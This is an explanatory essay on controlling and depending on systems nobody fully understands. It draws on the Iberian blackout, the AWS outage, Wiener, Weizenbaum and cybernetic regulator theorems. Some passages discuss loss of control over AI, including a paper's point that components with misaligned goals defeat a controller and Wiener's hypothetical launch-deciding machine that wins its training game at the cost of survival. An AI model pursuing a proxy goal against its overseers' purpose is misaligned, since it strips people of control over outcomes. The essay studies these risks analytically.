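# Control of systems that no one understands, and whether dependence on them can be undone

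## What does it mean to understand, control and depend on a system?

An electric grid is a network of power stations, lines, transformers and control rooms that supplies electricity to users. Almost everyone in an industrial country relies on one, and nobody understands a whole grid in detail. The first grid powered a handful of lamps from a water wheel in Godalming, England, in 1881, according to Works in Progress' *Magical systems thinking* (2025). Thousands of people then enlarged and altered the design over several decades, and no one person ever mapped out the finished system. People also rely on trading networks, old business software, automated aircraft and large language models (the programs behind AI chatbots), although no person or team can fully explain or predict what these systems do.

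Engineers and philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether people can control systems that no one understands, and over what happens to people who can no longer do without them. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use "understand", "control" and "depend" in different senses.

On 28 April 2025, shortly after half past twelve, continental Spain and Portugal lost all their grid power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the official account by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, describes how 49 experts worked from 12 May 2025 to 20 March 2026 to explain the failure. They found a kind of cascade that had never before blacked out a European grid. Rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives no single root cause. The blackout resulted from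 a combination of problems, each within some specialist's field: wind and solar plants did not react to changes in voltage, conventional generators gave ineffective support, the highest permitted voltage was close to the level at which generators disconnect, and staff had to switch some of the voltage-lowering equipment by hand.

### Four ways of not understanding a system

A person understands a system if they can explain and predict its behaviour well enough for a particular purpose. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rosenberg (1980) argued that incomprehensibility depends on the context in which someone uses a computer system and the criteria by which they judge it, and is not inherent in the system. Her example is an airline reservation system. The clerks who book seats on it every day may find it very clear, because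 they only need to know what to type and what will come back. The analysts who try to modify it find it very complex, because they need to know what else will change when they change one piece of code.

Rosenberg's definition of a "system" included the people who design, maintain and use the machine as well as the programs. This let her describe a failure that reading the code would not reveal. A system can be "functionally incomprehensible", meaning that its users cannot see how its workings relate to the problem they believe it is solving. She also held that the standard of understanding should depend on the stakes, and that an airline reservation system might reasonably meet a looser standard than a military command system. The claim that no one understands a system is therefore incomplete without a stated purpose.

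Even for a fixed purpose, understanding can be missing in several ways.

Often no individual understands a system but a group does. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, treats this as normal for software: no developer has to understand all of a program, so long as the team shares enough understanding to change it safely. Woods' theorem, quoted in *STELLA* (2020), a workshop report on failures in complex software, suggests why. It states that as a system grows more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it falls rapidly. Pooling knowledge gets around this limit, but only while the group stays together and its members remember who knows what. Storey describes a team of students who built a product quickly with the help of AI but came to a halt in week eight. Simple changes broke things in unexpected places, and nobody on the team could explain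 why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit. She argues that people who write code themselves, even bad code, form at least a partial picture of it, and that people who accept code from an AI may not. Her evidence here is one classroom story in support of a proposed framework, and she doesn't measure how common the problem is. Rosenberg raised a similar worry in 1980, writing that so many people work on a large system, over so long a time, that eventually no group is left who understand it well enough to guarantee its reliability.

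Understanding can also come too late to act on, a danger that the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised about fast machines in 1960. In Spain the first major loss of generation, 355 megawatts around Granada, came at 12:32:57. Two larger losses followed at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17, and by 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. At 12:32 the operators had connected about 58 per cent of the capacity of their shunt reactors, devices that pull voltage down, and ENTSO-E found that they could not connect the rest in time because manual switching takes too long. The event could be explained, and the panel's remedies use existing technology, but the explanation took ten months.

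Delay matters less when events unfold more slowly. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, cut off access to a database service that many of its other services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to two copies of a program that keeps the database service's internet addresses up to date. One copy, running unusually late, overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses. Engineers found the fault within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours. By then a separate system that manages the company's servers had fallen too far behind to catch up. The engineers had no established procedure for recovering it, and customers did not have normal service again until long after the original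 fault was understood.

A third possibility is that people know what a system does without knowing how it does it. Engineers call a system a black box when someone knows only its inputs and outputs. Rosenberg's benign example is MACSYMA, a large program that solves problems in integral calculus. Most of its users knew nothing about its code, but they knew the mathematics, so they could tell when an answer was wrong. She regarded this as real understanding, good enough for the users' purposes, but pointed out that the theory may reveal a mistake without showing which part of the code to repair. Users of many black boxes have no such theory to rely on. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes deep learning systems, which are often opaque because they derive their decisions from data. Someone who knows such a system only from its past behaviour is worse placed than a MACSYMA user,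 because a theory covers new cases and a record of past cases may not.

Finally, there may be systems that no human could understand at all. Rosenberg came near to this when she wrote that some computer applications are too large for anyone to understand usefully in detail. Her claim was only about detail, though, and she thought that a good theory of the problem could make up for much of the loss. The stronger claim is that no explanation short and simple enough for a person to follow would predict the system's behaviour well enough for the purpose at hand. That is very hard to establish, because people who can't understand a system now may only lack time, tools or colleagues, and even if every attempt at a full account fails, a rough one may be enough.

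One system can fit several of these descriptions. Understanding of the Iberian grid was shared on an ordinary day, but it came late on 28 April.

### Control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. This definition starts from what people want to achieve, whereas in everyday speech, controlling something means making it do what one wants. The paper excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals that only luck could deliver, such as winning a fair lottery. It also separates the entity that sets a goal, which may be a person, a company or a country, from the system the entity uses to reach it, though the two can overlap.

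On this account, control has four requirements. First, a delivery company, one of the paper's running examples, must be able to set and change its goals. When snow closes a road, it has to be able to send the parcels another way, delay them or give up on them. Second, it needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing a state, deciding what to do and acting on it. Sun in a driver's eyes can disrupt the sensing, alcohol the deciding, and failed brakes the acting. Third, the company needs requisite variety, roughly enough different responses for the disturbances it will meet. Fourth, the goals of its parts must be sufficiently aligned with its own. If it pays drivers a bonus for every barcode they scan at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the code and keep the parcel. The driver is then in control, but the company has lost control of the delivery, even though its trucks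 and scanners all work.

Understanding is not named among the four, but the control loop involves it, because Chin and colleagues hold that whoever or whatever makes the decisions must have a good model of the surroundings it acts on. How detailed that model must be, and what it must cover, is a separate dispute. Liu and Xu make understanding part of their definition of "meaningful human control", an idea that grew out of debates over autonomous weapons. They require that humans understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, can intervene effectively, and can trace responsibility for the outcome. This strict standard makes sense when the aim is to hold someone answerable for a death. But under that definition nobody can have meaningful control of a system that nobody understands, whatever the evidence. Chin and colleagues' broader definition suits an inquiry into whether control needs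 understanding, because it leaves the answer open.

Their definition also implies that control has levels. Suppose that the managers of an office building want to keep it within two degrees of 20 °C. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns on a heater or cooler to correct any difference. The thermostat has a control loop, but the managers set its goal. If the thermostat breaks, the managers lose control of the temperature, but the people in the building can still meet their more important goal of staying warm by putting on coats, plugging in electric heaters or going home.

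Control can also be complete at a lower level but missing at a higher one. A thermostat may hold a building at exactly 20 degrees through an empty weekend while the owner, who wants above all to save fuel, cannot change the setting. So it makes little sense to ask whether control of a system has been lost without saying who has lost it and over which goal.

Losses at a low level sometimes spread upwards. A delivery company that loses one truck sends another, but if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company can no longer deliver on time. On 28 April 2025 the loss spread from local voltages to the whole of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. ENTSO-E reports no significant disturbance in the rest of the European system, apart from a brief disruption in a small part of south-west France.

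Most people who adjust a thermostat don't know what is inside it, yet they control the temperature of the room perfectly well. The manufacturer knows, or the engineer who comes to repair it. Most everyday examples of control without understanding are like this, in that the person in control can ask someone who understands the system when something goes wrong. We can therefore learn little from these examples about a system that no one understands.

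### Dependence, switching off and withdrawal

People depend on a system when doing without it would cause them serious loss because no adequate substitute is ready. Two firms could therefore use the same database equally heavily and depend on it to very different degrees. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected by the AWS failure. During the outage, customers who had kept copies of their data tables in other regions could still reach them, although the copies did not stay fully up to date. Those customers had a fallback, a simpler or separate arrangement that can take over, while customers without one had to wait.

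Dependence and poor understanding tend to go together. Rosenberg's main thesis is that incomprehensible systems and the need to trust them are connected. People who cannot check a computer's output must either accept it or do the work themselves, which is rarely practical. Rosenberg cites John Kemeny, then president of Dartmouth College, who remarked that a salaried employee cannot spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. When users discover a fault that is too expensive to repair, they can abandon the system or adapt their habits to its quirks. Rosenberg observed that they often depend on it too much to consider going back to older ways.

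People who can switch a system off may still be unable to withdraw from it, which means to stop using it while keeping the functions it served. The ability to turn a system off is therefore not enough to make people safe from it. Operators can switch off a grid by opening the right circuits, but to withdraw from it, a country would need some other way to light its homes, pump its water and keep its hospitals running. The blackout was an involuntary shutdown with nothing to replace the grid, so the only remedy was to restore it. That took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

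The ability to switch a system off does not imply the ability to do without it, or the reverse. A farmhouse owner with a generator and enough fuel can withdraw from the electricity grid tomorrow but has no way to switch the grid off. The grid's operators can switch it off, but they still depend on it. If control means reaching one's goals, an off switch preserves control only over the goals that people can still reach once the system has stopped. Cutting a hospital's only power supply does not help someone whose goal is to keep the hospital running.

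People can sometimes stop using one part of a system and keep using the rest. After its outage, AWS disabled the automation that had deleted the addresses worldwide, and said it would repair the fault and add protections before turning the automation back on. Evidently, AWS could manage without the automation for a time but did not plan to do so permanently.

Withdrawal also assumes that people know which functions they need to keep, and they may not. *A Survey of Reverse Engineering and Program Comprehension* describes organisations whose old software has become the most current record of how they work, so staff consult it to answer basic questions about the business. Shutting the program down would remove the record along with the service. The older way of working may also have changed. Rosenberg relates that when Bank of America computerised its operations in the late 1960s, the designers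 found that no complete set of rules governed what the bank did. Staff had settled unusual cases informally, one at a time. The computer needed rules, so the bank adopted them, and they replaced personal judgement. Removing the machines later would not by itself have restored that judgement.

Two questions remain: whether people can keep control of a system that no one understands, and whether people who depend on such a system can withdraw from it. Answering one does not settle the other.

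## Why did Wiener and Weizenbaum think that control fails without understanding?

Two articles in the journal *Science* set out the classic argument that people cannot control what they do not understand. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can act too fast for the people in charge of them to keep control. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation. His *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) applied the argument to very large computer programs.

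Neither man numbered his premises, but Wiener's argument runs roughly like this:

1. A machine can do things that its designers did not foresee, and do them faster than people can follow.
2. People may be able to comprehend any machine sooner or later, but perhaps only after it has finished its work.
3. To prevent a disaster, people must know in time that they should step in. The power to stop the machine is not enough.
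4. They will know this in time only if their understanding keeps pace with the machine's performance.

It follows that people can lose control of a machine that they are still able to switch off. Weizenbaum added three premises about large programs:

5. By the time a very large program comes into use, no person or small team understands its inner workings.
6. Without detailed understanding, any substantial change is very likely to break the program, so its rules become immune to change.
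7. People come to depend on such programs and, past a certain threshold, cannot abandon them.

If all seven are true, people may be unable to correct a bad system or to leave it.

### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener first gave his article as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, when American industry was automating fast. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004). Wiener rejected the belief, which comforted many people, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and that they can therefore always interfere with a machine they have made. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts).

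The simplest game-playing programs rate every possible move on several features, such as the pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces. They multiply each rating by a fixed weight, add the results, and play the move with the highest score. Human opponents find such a program rigid and can learn tricks that beat it. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights best match the games won as opposed to those lost, and plays on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The programmer still knows every feature the program uses, but no longer has an effective understanding of how it arrives at a move or what the move is for.

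Wiener granted that people may, in principle, be able to comprehend every element of any machine's behaviour. But the work could take longer than the machine takes to run, or longer than any given number of years or generations, and people who criticise the machine after it has finished cannot change what it did. Real cases later occurred in automated trading, where failures can run their course within minutes.

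Wiener compared the people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia. Such a patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but cannot stand up because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about his body's position or whether he is about to fall. Similarly, people may have a working off switch but not know until too late when to press it. Wiener also imagined an automatic bottle factory run for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

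These two examples support less than the full argument needs. The patient lacked sensation, and a better theory of muscles would not have helped him stand. The factory owner lacked a count of unsold bottles, which a warehouse clerk who knew nothing about the machinery could have given him. Both cases show that control requires timely information about what a system is doing, but they don't show that it also requires an understanding of how the system works. Someone could therefore accept premise 3 (that people must know in time) while rejecting premise 4 (that they can know in time only if they understand the system).

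Some of Wiener's other examples make a better case for understanding. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water but does not know the spell to stop it. He can see the flood, but Wiener pointed out that he might drown while looking up the spell in his master's books. Amazon's engineers had a milder version of this problem when they had to recover their server-management system without an established procedure.

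The most serious example is a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Its programmers would have to train it on a war game, because fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. People could not rely on watching it in use to catch the mistake, since the first sign could be the disaster itself. They would have to predict its policy beforehand, and a good score in the war game would not be enough to do that.

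He advised that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they should be quite sure that the purpose they have put into it is the one they want. This resembles the alignment of goals that Chin and colleagues require for control. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because people can be sure of a purpose and still be wrong. The bottle manufacturer presumably thought that he wanted maximum productivity.

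### Rules that nobody knows

Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's 1960 article at length and called it remarkably prescient, but he was describing a different problem. Wiener's machines act too fast for people to understand them in time. The programs that worried Weizenbaum were hard to understand whatever their speed, because teams of programmers had put them together over many years. Different programmers had understood different parts, and most of them had left or moved on to other work by the time the programs came into use.

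Weizenbaum did not think that all large programs were like this. Dendral, a chemistry program, and Mathlab, a mathematics program, drew their knowledge from explicit theories, so users could check an answer against the theory, as MACSYMA's users could. But he described many of the programs that managers, governments and armed forces relied on as enormous patchworks of techniques that programmers had strung together until they worked. His examples were the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

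He concluded that people now make decisions based on rules and criteria that no one knows explicitly. He also concluded that these rules become immune to change, because anyone who makes substantial changes to a system without understanding how it works will probably make it inoperable.

Ignorance of the rules also affects responsibility. Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could then read what was written, imagine its human author, work out the author's values and disagree. He thought the Pentagon's systems had no authors in this sense. Policy makers who relied on them could believe they were still asking and answering the questions themselves, when no one was responsible for the machine's output any longer and no one had a basis for challenging it.

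Weizenbaum feared that, in the long run, such systems could grow but not otherwise change or disappear, so each generation would pass on larger systems than it had inherited. He observed that people filter and rework knowledge as they pass it on. A society that left this work to computers might end up with facts that had been fixed long ago. He returned to the idea of irreversible commitment in a 1976 book.

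He offered little evidence for this large conclusion. He did not examine any of the military systems in detail or report an attempt to change one. The one specific accident he described happened on 11 September 1971, when a programming error destroyed 117 weather balloons. He used it to show how much damage an error can do, and nothing in his account suggests that the program was too complicated to understand. His reasoning also has a gap, because programmers might be able to change a program substantially even if no one understands the whole of it. They might understand one part well enough to replace it, provided that they know how the other parts depend on it.

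### From reliance to trust

Premise 7, on dependence, covers little of how depending on a system affects people's thinking. Rosenberg, who wrote her thesis under Weizenbaum's supervision, tried to describe that effect. She argued that people who use systems whose operation they cannot explain, predict or trace cross a threshold from reliance to unjustified trust, and end up treating the machine as an authority.

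Her explanation is that people extend to machines the trust they place in one another. Any conversation takes some faith that the other person will know what one means, and between people this faith rests on certain experiences that all human beings share. Machines lack those experiences. Social pressure reinforces the habit of trusting them anyway. Rosenberg observed that employees who suggested checking up on a computer risked looking out of date and being passed over for promotion, and that some businesses bought computers largely because other businesses had them.

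Trust in a system that no one understands is justified only if something other than understanding can justify it. People trust bridges and medicines because of their record, and Rosenberg herself allowed that thorough testing can establish some confidence in a program. She added that even the most thorough testing cannot settle whether it is appropriate to rely on the program in a particular application.

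She opened the thesis with a passage from *Autonomous Technology* (1977), in which the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that no one can comprehend a technological society as a whole, because it has so many specialised parts and so many connections between them. In his view, people cannot adequately explain the man-made things they meet every day. They take it on faith that the parts usually work, that the specialists know what they are doing, and that the whole fits together reasonably well. Hong also quotes a remark in Winner's book by the microbiologist René Dubos, who thought that technology could not escape human control in theory but was in practice following an essentially independent course.

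According to Winner, every component may have an expert, and the trouble lies in the connections between components. The Iberian blackout, which had no single root cause, fits this description fairly well. But no one has ever needed to understand the whole of a society's technology for any practical purpose. Probably no one does understand it, and that is alarming only if someone can name a goal that people are failing to reach as a result.

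### Samuel's reply, and a belief that people can refuse

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had taught a computer to play checkers, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. The press covered the dispute, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page with a headline reporting that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over.

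Wiener and Samuel agreed about what the checkers program could do. Burck (1964) reports in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that it consistently beat Samuel, who attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed. In a few seconds it could carry out an analysis that would take a person years. But with this explanation Samuel conceded the point about speed. If a person needs years to follow what a machine does in seconds, knowing that the machine is only following instructions does not help the person who must decide whether to stop it. The bottle factory also follows its instructions exactly. Samuel's reply is evidence against the idea that machines have purposes of their own, but most of Wiener's argument does not depend on that idea.

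Burck also reports a better argument from Samuel. A machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how to proceed, and people must understand more before they can show it how to do more. Samuel concluded that people's ability to control a mechanical brain will grow with their understanding. He accepted that control depends on understanding, but he thought the understanding had to come before the machine, because people cannot build a clever machine without already knowing how it will work. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the human brain that acted independently of its makers, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

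Deep learning is evidence against Samuel on this point. Engineers choose the training method and data, and they can build a very capable system without knowing how it will reach its decisions. His own program, which adjusted how it judged positions, was a small step in that direction.

In draft comments on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's later writings showed an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation, and that these fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. Two decades without a catastrophe are some evidence about the computers of that period, but weaker evidence against a warning about what happens when machines' performance exceeds people's understanding of them. Samuel also supposed that the newest chips would have made Wiener more anxious.

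Wiener and Weizenbaum were less pessimistic than their argument suggests. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that the danger of machines getting the upper hand is "essentially intellectual laziness", which people can presumably cure. Weizenbaum went further and denied that giant computer systems, computer networks or speech recognition were inevitable. He wrote that to call them inevitable is to surrender one's humanity. He thought that people who do so either believe that society has already lost control of its technology or are excusing themselves on the ground that someone else will do the work if they don't. In his view, each computer scientist can and must decide whether to do it.

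This seems to contradict his claim that people cannot abandon such systems past a certain threshold. The two are consistent if people can refuse a system before the threshold but not after it, and his examples in this part of the article were mostly systems that nobody had yet built on a large scale. Early decisions are therefore very important, but it remains unclear how one person's refusal could stop a system that many others want. Engineers went on to build computer networks and speech recognition, which are now ordinary, although the individual's decision is still a real one.

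### What became of the operating systems?

Weizenbaum made one claim that can be tested against later events. He wrote that no one liked the operating systems of certain large computers, but that people could neither change them substantially nor do away with them, because too many users had become dependent on them. An operating system runs a computer's other programs and divides its memory and time among them. Weizenbaum named no examples, but OS/360, which IBM supplied for its System/360 mainframes from the mid-1960s, is an obvious candidate because it was very large and many customers had built their work around it.

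IBM did change it substantially. In the 1970s it added virtual memory, which lets programs use more memory than the machine physically has, and in 1974 it released MVS, a version that gave each job its own address space. Later versions lengthened addresses from 24 bits to 31 and then 64, so programs could use far more memory. IBM still sells their descendant, z/OS, which can run many programs from the 1960s unaltered.

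Other operating systems of the period did disappear. In 1973, the year after the article came out, MIT retired the Compatible Time-Sharing System, on which Weizenbaum had written ELIZA. Multics, an ambitious successor that MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began in the 1960s, lasted longer, but its last known installation closed in 2000.

This history counts against premise 6, that people cannot substantially change a large system without understanding it in detail. Either IBM's engineers managed without understanding the whole of OS/360, or they understood more of it than Weizenbaum supposed. The history doesn't show which. Three well-known systems are also a small sample, and a manufacturer with a large staff and paying customers could preserve knowledge of its system better than the users of a patchwork military system whose programmers had left. Weizenbaum also regarded an awkward operating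 system as a mere inconvenience, and worried far more about the systems that shaped policy.

Premise 7, on dependence, holds up better. IBM could replace much of the machinery inside OS/360, but it had to preserve the services and formats that its customers' programs relied on, or those programs would have stopped working. Those services and formats became very hard to change because so many people depended on them, even though the engineers understood them well enough to reproduce them in version after version.

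## Does a controller need a model of what it controls?

Wiener and Weizenbaum argued mostly from examples. Other cyberneticians tried to prove mathematically what a regulator needs in order to succeed. A regulator is whatever does the controlling, whether a device, a person or an institution. One of their results concerns how many responses a regulator needs. Another was published as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", a title that seems to settle the dispute in favour of understanding.

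### Enough different responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treated regulation as a game between a disturber and a regulator. The disturber picks a row of a table, then the regulator sees which row it is and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. The regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

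Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator never changed its response, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. If the table has r rows and c columns, the regulator then cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. It has to pick one cell in every row, and because each outcome appears at most once in each column, a single outcome can cover at most c rows.

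Suppose that 12 kinds of weather would leave an office building between 0 and 11 degrees too cold, and that its heating has three settings, which add 0, 1 or 2 degrees. In the three mildest kinds of weather, the right setting brings the building exactly to its target. In the next three, the settings can produce a uniform result only by leaving the building 3 degrees too cold. The shortfall is 6 degrees in the three after that, and 9 in the coldest three. There are therefore four outcomes (12/3), and no regulator with three settings can produce fewer, however accurate its model of the weather. A fourth setting would reduce the number to three, and holding the building at one temperature would take 12 settings.

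This is the law of requisite variety. Ashby usually wrote it with logarithms, so that the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. In bits, the example gives 3.585 − 1.585 = 2, which corresponds to four outcomes. The law concerns only the number of different outcomes, not how bad they are. A manager who used the highest setting in all the colder weather would get a warmer building, but also a larger number of different temperatures.

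If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(kc). For example, better insulation might do part of the regulating by making the 12 kinds of weather feel like six indoors. Then k is 2 and the minimum is two outcomes.

No invention can overturn the law, because it is a mathematical fact about tables, not an experimental result. It sets only a minimum, so a regulator with plenty of responses may still choose badly among them. The law also limits what a regulator can do with poor information. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers can each send 60 letters a minute, at two bits a letter, for eight hours a day. Together they can send him 576,000 bits a day, but he would need ten million to counter every move.

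So a regulator must be able to tell disturbances apart and respond to them differently, but the law does not require it to know how they cause damage.

### The good regulator theorem

Designers had treated making a model of the system as one option among several. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) tried to prove that a regulator needs one.

The theorem involves the state of the system, S, the regulator's action, R, and the outcome, Z, which follows from the state and the action by a fixed rule. Each state occurs with a fixed probability. A regulator is described by the probability with which it takes each action in each state, so it may act at random. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

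H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby considered other measures of success, such as whether outcomes stay within a set of good ones. They preferred entropy because it also works when people can only sort outcomes into classes, such as the species of fish caught in a trawl.

The theorem is that, among the regulators that reach the lowest possible entropy, the simplest choose their action as a function of the system's state, R = h(S). "Simplest" here means that the regulator always takes the same action in a given state.

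An office building with a heater and a cooler can serve as an example. The cooler cuts out unless the building is hot.

| State of the weather | Heater on | Both off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | comfortable | cold | cold |
| Cold wind | comfortable | cold | cold |
| Mild | hot | comfortable | comfortable |
| Heatwave | hot | hot | comfortable |

One suitable function h turns the heater on in frost and in a cold wind, leaves both machines off in mild weather, and turns the cooler on in a heatwave. The building is then always comfortable, and the entropy is zero.

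The proof goes as follows:

1. Take a regulator that has the lowest possible entropy. Suppose that in some state it sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. In mild weather, for instance, it might toss a coin between leaving both machines off (comfortable) and turning the heater on (hot).
2. One of these outcomes is at least as likely overall as the other. If the four kinds of weather are equally common and the regulator acts correctly in the rest, "comfortable" has a probability of 7/8 and "hot" 1/8. The entropy is about 0.54 bits.
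3. Now let the regulator take the action that leads to the likelier outcome slightly more often, and the other action slightly less often. The two probabilities become more unequal while their sum stays the same, and this always lowers the entropy.
4. The regulator therefore did not have the lowest possible entropy, which contradicts step 1. So in any given state, all the actions that an optimal regulator ever takes must lead to the same outcome.
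5. If it has several such actions in some state, it can keep one and drop the others without affecting the outcome. Once it has done this for every state, one action is left for each, and that is the function h.

### How coarse can the model be?

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's states mapped by the function h. This is a weak sense of the word. Frost and a cold wind call for the same action, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the heater. A regulator that turned the cooler on in mild weather as well as in a heatwave would do just as well, and its actions would distinguish only two conditions. In a town that had only frost and cold winds, a heater left on permanently would be a perfect regulator. It would still satisfy the theorem, because a function may assign the same action to every state, but its "model" would contain no information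 about the weather.

The theorem also does not justify the word "every" in the paper's title. A regulator that tosses a coin in mild weather to decide whether to turn on the cooler is optimal, but its action is not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the theorem does not strictly show what Conant and Ashby's title claims, and credits earlier blog posts with the same observation.

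A more serious gap is that the proof does not address how the regulator works internally. It treats the regulator's action as depending directly on the system's state, as if the regulator could read that state. Finding out the state is often the hard part of control, and one might expect a regulator to need an internal model of the system to do it. A list of four instructions taped to the boiler would satisfy the theorem, although it involves no prediction or inference.

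The measure of success is also loose, because a steady outcome counts as success even if it is a bad one. A system that kept the office at 40 °C in all weathers would have zero entropy, but the office would be too hot to work in. The theorem covers only regulators that reach the minimum entropy, so it doesn't apply to one that is very good but falls short of it.

The theorem leaves out people, which is its most important omission for the dispute between Wiener and his critics. A caretaker could follow the list on the boiler without knowing anything about heat, and an engineer could have arrived at the list by trial and error. Conant and Ashby allow that a model may develop as people improve a regulator, without anyone setting out to build one. The theorem therefore cannot show that anyone must understand a system to control it.

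One of their comments does support Wiener's side. If the probabilities of the states change, the best function h may change too. A regulator that was optimal when it was installed may therefore need changing later, and someone or something has to notice when it does.

### A model that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple, lifelike agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, which seem to be counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's theorem. Virgo and colleagues change what counts as a model and prove a theorem that covers a much wider range of regulators, including these agents.

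The agent's internal state determines its action, the environment responds, and the resulting sensor signal changes the internal state. An observer chooses a set of good conditions, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if, from at least one group of starting conditions, it and its environment stay within that set forever. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about what condition its environment might be in, and each change of state as an update of those beliefs on new evidence. The proof covers systems that change in discrete steps and involve no chance.

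Virgo and colleagues say explicitly that the model depends on the observer as well as the agent. The agent's behaviour must have patterns that make the interpretation work, but the observer decides what counts as good, and another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same device. The model may also be trivial, which is how they explain the apparent counterexamples. A device with only one internal state, for instance, can have only one belief, which never changes. Because the theorem applies so widely, we can learn little from it about what any particular regulator contains, and even less about what its owner understands.

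### Control from outside the box

Ashby also described how to control a system without opening it. The problem of the black box arose in electrical engineering, sometimes with an actual sealed box. When a secret bomb-sight developed a fault, for example, someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

Ashby's method is to vary the inputs, write down each input and output in order, and look for regularities. In one of his examples, a box has two input settings, here called A and B, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. A record of 17 observations contains 16 transitions from one output to the next. Whenever the same combination of setting and output recurs, the same output follows it, so the experimenter can condense the record into a table of what comes next:

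| Setting | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | f | j | j | f |
| B | h | not observed | h | f |

This is enough for an operator to control the box with no idea what is in it. To get output f, the operator can choose setting A and leave it there, which brings the box to f within two steps from any output and keeps it there. Setting B brings it from f or j to h and keeps it there.

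The blank cell shows the weakness of the method. Nobody tried setting B while the output was g, and nobody can now, because neither setting brings g back. Ashby's most dramatic example of losing a state for good is a new type of enemy mine exploding while investigators study it. Statistical tests can limit the risk from such gaps only to the extent that future conditions resemble the tested ones.

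Real boxes are often less regular. If the same input and output lead to different results, Ashby suggested settling for predictable averages or adding variables. A chemist, for example, might discover that traces of chloride explain an erratic reaction. A longer history can also make up for parts that the observer cannot see. Ashby imagined visiting a friend whose dog cringes in a corner when a car goes past. The behaviour makes no sense until the friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months ago.

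Ashby thought that people treat most objects as black boxes. A child can learn to ride a bicycle knowing only that pressing the pedals turns the wheels. The operator of a black box still has knowledge, in the form of a model that preserves some of the system's structure and that the operator can use to predict its behavior, but lacks an explanation of that behavior. This hardly matters for a box with four outputs, but no one could ever complete a table of its behavior for a system with millions of states.

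### Very large and exceedingly complex systems

Ashby called a system "very large" if it was too rich and complex for a particular observer with particular resources. A gas was very large for a nineteenth-century physicist who wanted to calculate its behaviour from the motion of each particle. Ashby advised such an observer to give up trying to know the whole system, and to look for partial knowledge that is complete in itself and sufficient for the practical purpose.

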